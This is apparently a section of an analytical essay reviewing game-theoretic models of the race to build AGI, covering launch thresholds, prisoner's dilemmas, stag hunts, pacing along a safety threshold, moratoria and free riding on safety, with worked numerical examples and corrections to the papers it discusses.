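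The size of the disaster affects behaviour in this model through enmity, which is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, with both measured from the value of winning. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, enmity is 0.5 when a disaster is worth −10, but only 0.1 when it is worth −90. When two teams each know their own skill, this change lowers the risk from 19 to 10 percent. The teams take more care because each one's own precautions determine what happens if it wins.

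### When the catastrophe is shared

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when a rival launches. Two players, such as the United States and China, are racing to launch AGI. The first to launch is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Launching costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. An unsafe one costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

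leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. Leading is better whenever V is above

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

But a launch is worthwhile in itself, compared with a world in which nobody launches, only if the leader's payoff is positive. That requires V to be above

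V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

If S = 0, I = 10 and π = 0.8, V_P is 12.5 whatever the size of D, while V_S is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. If V is 20 and D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, even though both would be better off at zero if nobody launched. Tan calls the range of V between V_P and V_S the "suicide region".

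The paper's condition for this region to exist contains an error. It still depends on V, although V should drop out when one threshold is compared with the other. The two formulas above give

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)),

as long as S is below one half. If the winner takes everything, any positive D creates the region. With S = 0.25 and the other numbers unchanged, D has to be above 25, and with S = 0.4 it has to be above 100. (The paper also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when it measures the region's width, but it is right that the region grows with D.)

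Although the region is wider, players launch in exactly the same circumstances as before, because V_P stays at 12.5. A larger catastrophe only makes more of those launches worse than no launch at all.

Tan's social planner counts both players' losses, so it should launch only if V is above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 62.5 when D is 100. This threshold is still too low if AGI threatens people outside the two competing countries, because the planner doesn't count their losses.

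### If the rival might not launch

The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to launch when the first player waits. The following extension is not in Tan's paper. Let q be the probability that the rival launches, suppose that the winner takes everything, and give both players zero if nobody launches. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and launching is better if V is above

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

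| Chance that the rival launches | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The top row is Tan's V_P and the bottom row is V_S. Everywhere else, the size of the catastrophe matters. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival holds back triples the threshold when D is 1,000. With V at 20, a player should launch only if the rival's chance of launching is above 70 percent when D is 100, or above 97 percent when D is 1,000. A player who cites the rival as a reason to launch therefore needs stronger evidence that the rival will launch when the possible catastrophe is larger.

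Tan's comparisons fit this pattern. In a nuclear standoff, he assumes that a side that does not strike will survive, so the threshold for a first strike rises with D, as in the bottom row. He also accepts that if monitoring shows a rival cannot launch for a long time, the leader can ignore the race and launch only if the expected payoff is positive. He justifies the top row by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. But companies sometimes hold back, as Anthropic has by putting off training its next model even though its competitors could go ahead. That delay is short and concerns training, so it is weak evidence about what a company would do with a finished AGI.

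Tan's thresholds also leave out what a player could gain from another year of safety research, because he compares leading with following at a single moment. Yet he assumes that the chance of a safe system grows with research, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the years of safety research and λ is the rate of progress.

Suppose five years of research have brought π to 0.8, and a sixth would bring it to about 0.855. With V at 20 and D at 100, launching now is worth −14 and launching in a year is worth about −7.4. If the rival launches first, still with a 20 percent risk, the player who waited gets −20. If these are the only two launch dates available, the player should wait if the rival's chance of launching during that year is below about 52 percent. With D at 1,000, the limit rises to about 90 percent, because the same improvement in safety prevents a much larger loss.

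The value of q depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. A rival that expects a launch has more reason to launch first, but if each side expects the other to wait, both may hold back.

### Which rivals are dangerous to wait for

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it less risky. This depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far the laggard is behind the leader. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader facing such a laggard can use its lead to learn how to reduce the risk.

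A highly hostile laggard that is close behind is more dangerous, because it is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. A leader that extends its lead over a hostile rival to gain time for safety could therefore provoke the reckless launch it was trying to avoid. ChinaTalk's estimate that China is six or seven months behind isn't enough to determine which case applies, because that also depends on how the Chinese government views an American victory.

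Tan describes a similar danger from monitoring. When both players are far from AGI, reliable monitoring can reassure them and make delay easier. Late in the race, a lagging player may learn from monitoring that its rival is about to launch, and may then launch an unsafe system first.

Safety research can also make a rival more willing to deploy a dangerous technology, an effect economists call risk compensation. The same 2022 paper finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can do less good than expected or even increase the danger. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if deployed, and a state has a 30 percent chance of deploying it. The overall risk is 6 percent. If research halves the chance of disaster to 10 percent but raises the chance of deployment to 70 percent, the overall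 risk rises to 7 percent. A developer that waits in order to do safety research should therefore consider who else will use the results.

### Believing that one's own system is safer

Developers may also launch early because they think a rival's system would be more dangerous than theirs. Write π_self for the chance that a player gives its own system of being safe and π_rival for the chance it gives the rival's. If the winner takes everything and the rival is sure to launch, Tan shows that the advantage of leading is

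π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". With π_self at 0.8, π_rival at 0.75 and D at 100, the premium lowers the launch threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. With D at 1,000, the premium is 50, five times the cost of launching, so the player should launch even if the system has no economic value. A larger potential catastrophe now makes the player launch sooner, so the players who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

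This result also depends on what the rival will do. If the rival launches with probability q, launching first makes a catastrophe less likely only if

1 − π_self < q(1 − π_rival).

In the example, the player's own launch has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting leads to one with probability 0.25q, so a larger D favors launching only if q is above 80 percent. If q is 50 percent, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from about 22 to about 106. A developer that says it must launch first for the sake of safety is therefore claiming that its system is safer than a rival's and that the rival would very probably launch if the developer waited. The argument also assumes that the developer's launch will stop the rival's.

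Each player may believe that it is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Tan gives Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of companies whose leaders have justified taking part in the race by saying they are safer than their rivals. He connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", a term from a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The curse arises when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, so the most optimistic one decides the outcome. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a launch safe enough, the chance that at least one will launch is 41 percent.

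The curse and the saviour premium are separate problems. The curse can occur without a race, because it requires only that several parties judge the same danger and that any of them can act alone. The premium arises only if a player thinks someone else would launch a worse system.

### Warning shots

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would do little by itself, although some people hope it would frighten governments and companies into slowing down. The disaster might persuade the players that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect V_P. If each player believes that its own system is safer, a larger D would even speed up the race. He makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

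His equations support a weaker conclusion, that a warning shot would be nearly useless only if the players learned nothing from it about safety or about each other. A disaster caused by an unsafe system would probably also change the players' estimates of π. If they lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5, V_P would rise from 12.5 to 20, because a less reliable system is a less valuable prize. The effect of a larger D depends on q. At a q of 50 percent, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 25 to 137.5. A disaster would also lower q if it made each player think the other had become more cautious.

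### Making the first launch less attractive

Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to penalize only the leader if its system proves unsafe. The penalty appears only in the leader's payoff, so it doesn't cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2D raises the race threshold to the planner's level, since the leader must then consider both players' losses. With D at 100, the penalty is 200 and the threshold is 62.5.

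Nobody could afford such a penalty before an existential catastrophe or collect it afterward. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money before a launch and lose it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. His formula, which charges them only after a disaster, requires a penalty of 200. If they lose the deposit after every uncertified launch, it only has to be 2(1 − π)D, or 40. Tan acknowledges that a penalty of twice the cost of global ruin is infeasible, but notes that even a smaller one raises the threshold.

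Enforcement is a bigger problem. A government can demand a deposit from companies under its own law, but Tan's players are sovereign states, and no regulator has authority over them. The proposal therefore suits a race between companies in one country better than a race between the United States and China.

His other proposal is to give the follower part of the prize. The share needed to reach the planner's threshold is

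S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40 percent when D is 100 and about 49 percent when D is 1,000. At 50 percent, nobody gains by leading, because the follower receives the same prize without paying the cost of launching. Tan thinks this would also calm the last stage of the race, when monitoring alone might provoke a sprint.

He suggests doing this through a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a version in which firms commit to donating a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the leader gives away 40 percent of the prize and none of it reaches the follower, the race threshold rises only to about 21, compared with 62.5 when the follower receives the 40 percent. The clause is therefore more effective if the donations benefit the likely losers of the race.

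The leader must also keep its promise to share the prize. Tan assumes that AGI would let its owner dominate the other side in every domain. If so, the loser could not force the winner to share, and a rival that expected this would race just as hard as it would without the promise. The promise is more credible when the winner still depends on courts, customers or trading partners.

### How many firms are racing

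More competitors make it more likely that someone launches during a delay. In the earlier example with D at 100, waiting a year was worthwhile if the chance of a rival's launch was below about 52 percent. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of launching that year, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with one rival and 57 percent with eight.

The number of firms also affects how they use their resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

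In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles Tan's reasoning, but here whether firms race at an expected loss depends on market size, which a government could influence through its merger policy.

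The same cut-off determines whether limiting resources, such as computing power, makes AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the danger is opposite above and below the cut-off. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because the firms can put them into both speed and precautions, so restricting computing power there could do harm. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

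Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Tan about what a single firm can achieve. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect. In Tan's model, a player can only launch or wait, and a player who waits loses. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a rival chooses how much to spend on speed, and it has less reason to sacrifice safety when its competitors are slower. But competitors can respond only to a commitment they can see and believe, so a firm that slows down in secret makes its own system safer without giving its rivals a reason to slow down.

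## Joint restraint and free riding

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a firm that credibly slows down can lead its competitors to slow down too. Tan thinks each side will race out of fear of the other. Much of this disagreement is about which game the rivals are playing, which depends on how large the danger is, who bears it, and how much a second developer adds to it. Until the discussion turns to free riding, "waiting" means holding back AI development.

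### How the level of risk changes the game

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small game about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one still. Two players, either companies or countries, each choose whether to start this process. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1, but each process started causes expected damage of r to both players. The table shows what one player gets in each case.

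| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 0.75, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| r = 1.5, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| r = 1.5, risks do not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks are additive, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. At r = 0.25, both players start, and both are better off than if neither had started.

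At r = 0.75, each player still gains 0.25 by starting, but if both start, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. Conitzer's game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever r is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, a promise to hold back isn't enough, because each player would gain by breaking it.

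At r = 1.5, starting harms a player more than it helps, so neither starts, and they need no agreement.

The bottom row has the same r but a different kind of risk. Perhaps these processes always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger. If the rival holds back, a player should hold back too, because 0 is better than −0.5. If the rival starts, any damage will happen anyway, so the player might as well start and collect the benefit. This is a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

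In a stag hunt, the players need to trust each other but don't need to change their incentives. If q is the chance that the rival starts, holding back is better when q is below 1 − 1/r. This threshold is 1/3 when r is 1.5 and 9/10 when r is 10. The size of the damage stops mattering only if the rival is certain to start, as in Tan's model of the launch race.

Conitzer compares this case to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other is no safer for not lighting any. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, since not lighting them is the natural starting point. His best explanation is that the tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles and kept the habit when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI developers may similarly expect each other to press ahead because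 they always have.

He thinks the risks probably add up only partially. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between about 0.67 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, a player should hold back even if the rival goes ahead. Whether a treaty could sustain itself therefore depends on how much danger a second developer adds, as well as on how dangerous the first one is.

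The game assumes that both players agree on r and face a yes-or-no choice. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate r. At a workshop he attended in October 2026, participants tried to list conditions for proceeding safely, and their suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring the AI would not colonise space. He also notes that real development may have no single starting moment, although developers could create one by agreeing on a clear red line.

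### When speed only takes the prize from a rival

In Conitzer's game, starting creates a benefit that both players can enjoy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models a race in which speed only affects who wins. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is sure to develop AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger, and c is no higher if both do.

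Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is larger. Take invented numbers, with A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 18. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and both end up 10 worse off, with the same chance of winning as before. If c is 30, two countries that trust each other will both keep to the baseline. But mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country that slows down alone loses 18 and avoids none of the danger.

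By the formula, with these numbers, a prisoner's dilemma can trap the two countries in a race that leaves each of them worse off by at most 18. If a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, the problem becomes one of trust. A country that thinks its rival will accelerate with probability q should then keep to the baseline if q is below 1 − 18/c, which is 40 percent when c is 30 and 82 percent when c is 100.

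This conclusion requires both countries to recognise the danger. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 100, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will accelerate too if it knows this. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries share an estimate of c, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Each country keeps to the baseline as long as the other does, and accelerates forever once the other has accelerated. If the two speeds bring the same income in the meantime, this threat sustains restraint when

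c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

When p is 0.9, c has to exceed only 1.8 instead of 18, because a country that cheats gains an advantage for just one round before its rival responds. When p is 0.1, c has to exceed 16.2. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is far off. The threat of retaliation works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

Other analysts also doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first, two assumptions that might lead the United States to race. They argue that, under the same assumptions, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states should prefer joint restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium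 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that do this with no government to restrain them. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

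There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits has a positive hazard rate, which may rise with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, two equally capable firms at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down or pauses for it unless the leader would profit more by racing on. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give a race from the threshold its actual value.

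- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study keeps them pacing forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and a hazard smaller than this doesn't outweigh the gain. The upper cut-off concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows willingly only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

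Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent, and a year of racing by its rival lowers them by 10 percent. The effective annual hazards are then as follows.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full development speed | Only racing | Racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 8% | 8 to 16% | Above 16% |
| 50% | Below 5% | 5 to 10% | Above 10% |
| 90% | Below 1% | 1 to 2% | Above 2% |

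Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold, but it doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, racing stays stable when the hazard is small enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

In the middle column, the firms face a problem of trust much like a stag hunt. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples fits the table's second row if their unit of time is ten years. The effective hazard is 9 percent and the discount rate is 30 percent. A firm with a small lead, exactly at the threshold, gets 3.45 years of its current profits if it races at once. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, it gets 3.40. If the rival catches up and then paces too, it gets about 3.70 by their formulas. The leader should therefore slow down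 only if it expects the rival to stop racing once they are level.

Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. In this example, the hazard rises by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing. Halving the discount rate to 15 percent raises the effective hazard from 9 to about 12.6 percent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard above the threshold were constant, the discount rate would not affect the cut-offs.

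Firms that are willing to pace along the threshold may still not return to it once they are far above it, because they would have to give up growth and bear the risk while safety caught up. With a constant hazard of 9 percent and the other numbers unchanged, two firms at the same level would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months, and would otherwise both keep racing. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before the firms are far past what they can safely control.

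In the low-hazard case, firms race because racing is more profitable for both of them, so more trust between them would not stop the race. If a disaster would also harm millions of people outside the firms, racing could still be terrible for society. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

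### Hidden progress

Firms usually develop AI models internally before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing.

In the intermediate range of hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table's second row, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 30 percent, the longest lag that allows pacing is about five months at a hazard of 5.5 percent, two years at 7 percent and six years at 9 percent. These lengths depend on invented numbers, but they show that secrecy does the most damage when the firms only weakly prefer pacing. Above the upper cut-off, pacing survives any lag.

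Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag, and that firms may gain by committing to reveal their progress. Their calculation probably understates the case for these measures, because it assumes that a model is harmless until a firm deploys it. A model that escaped or caused damage during internal use would add danger that the rival could not see or respond to.

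### When would states choose a moratorium?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that it can't last, because each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests this argument with a game between a leading state and a laggard. Each state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins.

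The model has four main inputs:

- the capability gap between the two states;
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 if the loser does just as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty σ, which determines how far skill and speed decide the outcome.

Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

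C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1,

where B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing. Applying these conditions to each state gives four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C for each when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

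| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two equally matched states should therefore both pause, without needing to trust each other, if each thinks that losing control would be at least nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state that equates loss of control with human extinction might well think so. A larger lead lowers this threshold, because the leader can pause and still expect to win. But a larger lead may also result in Subversion, in which one state's restraint gives the other an opportunity.

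The two cut-offs depend heavily on the inputs. For equally matched states, lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 moves them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ moves them to about 0.8 and 2.2. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, they would be 2.9 and 5.2. The higher cut-off falls here because, in the model, a state gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes, so a less dangerous race also gives it a smaller advantage over a pausing rival.

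Two of the model's terms are misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, and a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict. "Pausing" is misleading because a state that pauses can still win, so the choice is between a fast, dangerous route and a slower, completely safe one. The formulas don't apply to a ban that stopped both states from building superintelligence, because such a ban would remove the prize as well as the danger.

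Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly perceive the danger. They cite open letters, the new government institutes for AI safety, and polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure C, because people who worry about losing control of AI can worry even more about losing to China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that explains the paper for general readers, is more cautious. It acknowledges that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain by racing, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if both sides wanted one.

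### Each laboratory counts only part of the danger

A laboratory that slows down makes the others safer too, but it bears the commercial loss alone. This is an example of free riding, in which someone benefits from a precaution that others pay for and therefore does too little themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much free riding adds to a race between three laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three own. Only one wins the commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it.

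Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard before the laboratories accepted it. Under a common rule, all three should accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A laboratory that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. The prize adds another 0.075, so a racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 0.083, some 33 times the common threshold.

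| What each laboratory takes into account | Months from automated coding to AI better than top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the hazard it adds | 18 | 75% |
| The prize, and all of the hazard it adds | About 37 | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the hazard it adds | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |

Either change on its own greatly slows the race, because the two causes multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. However, the prize's large role is partly built into the calculation, because Gan chose the prize's sensitivity to speed so that the race would take 18 months. Gan also took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The table therefore describes one scenario and is not a forecast.

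One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Whether its rivals follow depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what they would own anyway. In Gan's main case, a slight slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others, and a larger one makes them slow down only part of the way. If all three promised to keep to the common pace, each would gain by breaking the promise. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. However, each laboratory chooses its pace only once and can't punish a rival that cheats, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

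Free riding can also slow a race. Suppose that every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about how to make AI more capable. None could get ahead, and each would have less reason to do research that helped its rivals just as much. Gan finds that the laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. He acknowledges that, in practice, companies publish their findings late and keep some of them private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

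### Waiting for someone else to pay

In the failures described so far, each player moves too soon. When precautions protect everyone, each player may instead wait for another to act. Waiting here means putting off one's own precaution while AI development continues.

Suppose the loss of 100 in the two-date example would fall equally on two countries, and either could avert it for both at a cost of 12. If the choice is now or never, the precaution saves 20 on average. But a country that paid for it alone would spend 12 to save itself 10, so neither pays. Both would gain by splitting the cost, since each would pay 6 to save 10.

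Now suppose each country would lose 100. Each would pay 12 alone to avoid an expected loss of 20, but would rather the other did. If they decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with probability 0.4. The chance that nobody pays is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. With five countries in the same position, it rises to about 53 percent, because each relies more on the others. The countries can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will pay. This is easier than escaping a prisoner's dilemma, because the country chosen has no reason to back out if nobody else will step in.

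This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues consider it an unrealistic model of the race to AGI itself. It fits preparation better, since published safety research, for example, is useful to every developer, including those who contributed nothing.

Free riding on safety research can also undermine joint restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. But if the threshold depends on research that each firm would rather leave to the other, it will rise more slowly. Suppose the effective hazard is 6 percent and free riding lowers the threshold's speed from 50 to 20 percent of full development speed. In the table above, the firms then move from a case where they could pace to one where they can only race. Public money for safety research could therefore make it easier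 for firms to restrain themselves, as well as make their products safer.

### Waiting for someone else to find out

Decision-makers can also use evidence that others gathered, so when several could each obtain the same information, each may wait for the others to do so. Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation, and well-known treatments include Chamley and Gale (1994) and Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005).

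In Gans's example of learning from use, the probability of harm is 0.3. A country on its own should try AI, because it expects to lose 0.5 while experimenting and gain 0.63 afterwards.

If two such countries can watch each other, a country that waits while the other experiments gets the 0.63 without the loss. Each therefore wants the other to go first. In the equilibrium where they choose independently, each tries AI with a probability of only about 21 percent, and there is about a 63 percent chance that neither does. Waiting here means delaying the use of AI, and the result is too little experimentation.

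Governments can also free ride on tests that would inform a decision to restrain AI. In the two-date example, an immediate test that is right four times in five is worth 4.16 to a government deciding alone. If the result will be public, each government may leave the testing to another, and all of them may decide without a test result.

The incentive to let others experiment first is weaker for the most dangerous systems, because it depends on the damage staying with whoever runs the experiment. If the first failure could harm everyone, a country that waits learns from the experiment but is still exposed to the harm. It may also lose the benefits of being first. A company might therefore wait for others to discover how AI affects students or employees, while racing them to build a system that could endanger everyone.

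### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Countries may find it easier to share the cost of a precaution if they know exactly how much is enough. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold for a catastrophe undermined cooperation far more than uncertainty about the catastrophe's size.

An invented example, which is not their design, shows why this might happen. Five countries can each spend up to 10 on a joint defence. If the total falls short of a threshold, each country loses 20. The table compares outcomes when different things are uncertain, assuming the countries care only about average costs.

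| What the countries know | What one more unit of spending does for the country that pays | Can they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 30 and the loss is 20 | Prevents the whole loss if the total is one short | Yes, with 6 each |
| The threshold is 30 and the loss is 10 or 30, with equal chances | The same, on average | Yes, with 6 each |
| The threshold is anywhere from 10 to 50 and the loss is 20 | Saves 0.5 at most | No, each spends nothing |

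With a known threshold, a country that expects the others to spend 6 each should also spend 6, since it would otherwise save 6 and lose 20. If it expects them to spend nothing, it should spend nothing too, because it can't reach the threshold of 30 alone. The game is therefore a stag hunt. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change these choices, because the average loss is the same.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50, no country's contribution is decisive at any point. An extra unit costs a country 1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one fortieth, which reduces its expected losses by at most 0.5. Each country therefore spends nothing, whatever the others do. But each unit within that range would save the five countries 2.5 in total, and all of them would be better off if each spent its full 10, so uncertainty has turned the stag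 hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Better knowledge of the threshold can reverse this change. If research narrowed the range to between 25 and 35, each extra unit within that range would save the contributing country 2, and the countries could sustain contributions of 7 each. A calculation for a single decision-maker leaves out this benefit of research, because the benefit comes from changing how the parties behave towards each other.

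AI resembles the bottom row of the table more than the top. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or how much safety research it would take to prevent that. Developers could disagree about whether they had already gone too far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is, so the model probably makes pacing look easier than it would be.

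A larger loss could offset some of this uncertainty. If each country in the example stood to lose 50 instead of 20, an extra unit would save it up to 1.25 even with the widest range, and all five could sustain full contributions. A government that believes its whole population is at risk might therefore pay for precautions despite not knowing the threshold. Experiments can't test this well because researchers can't expose participants to a loss on that scale.

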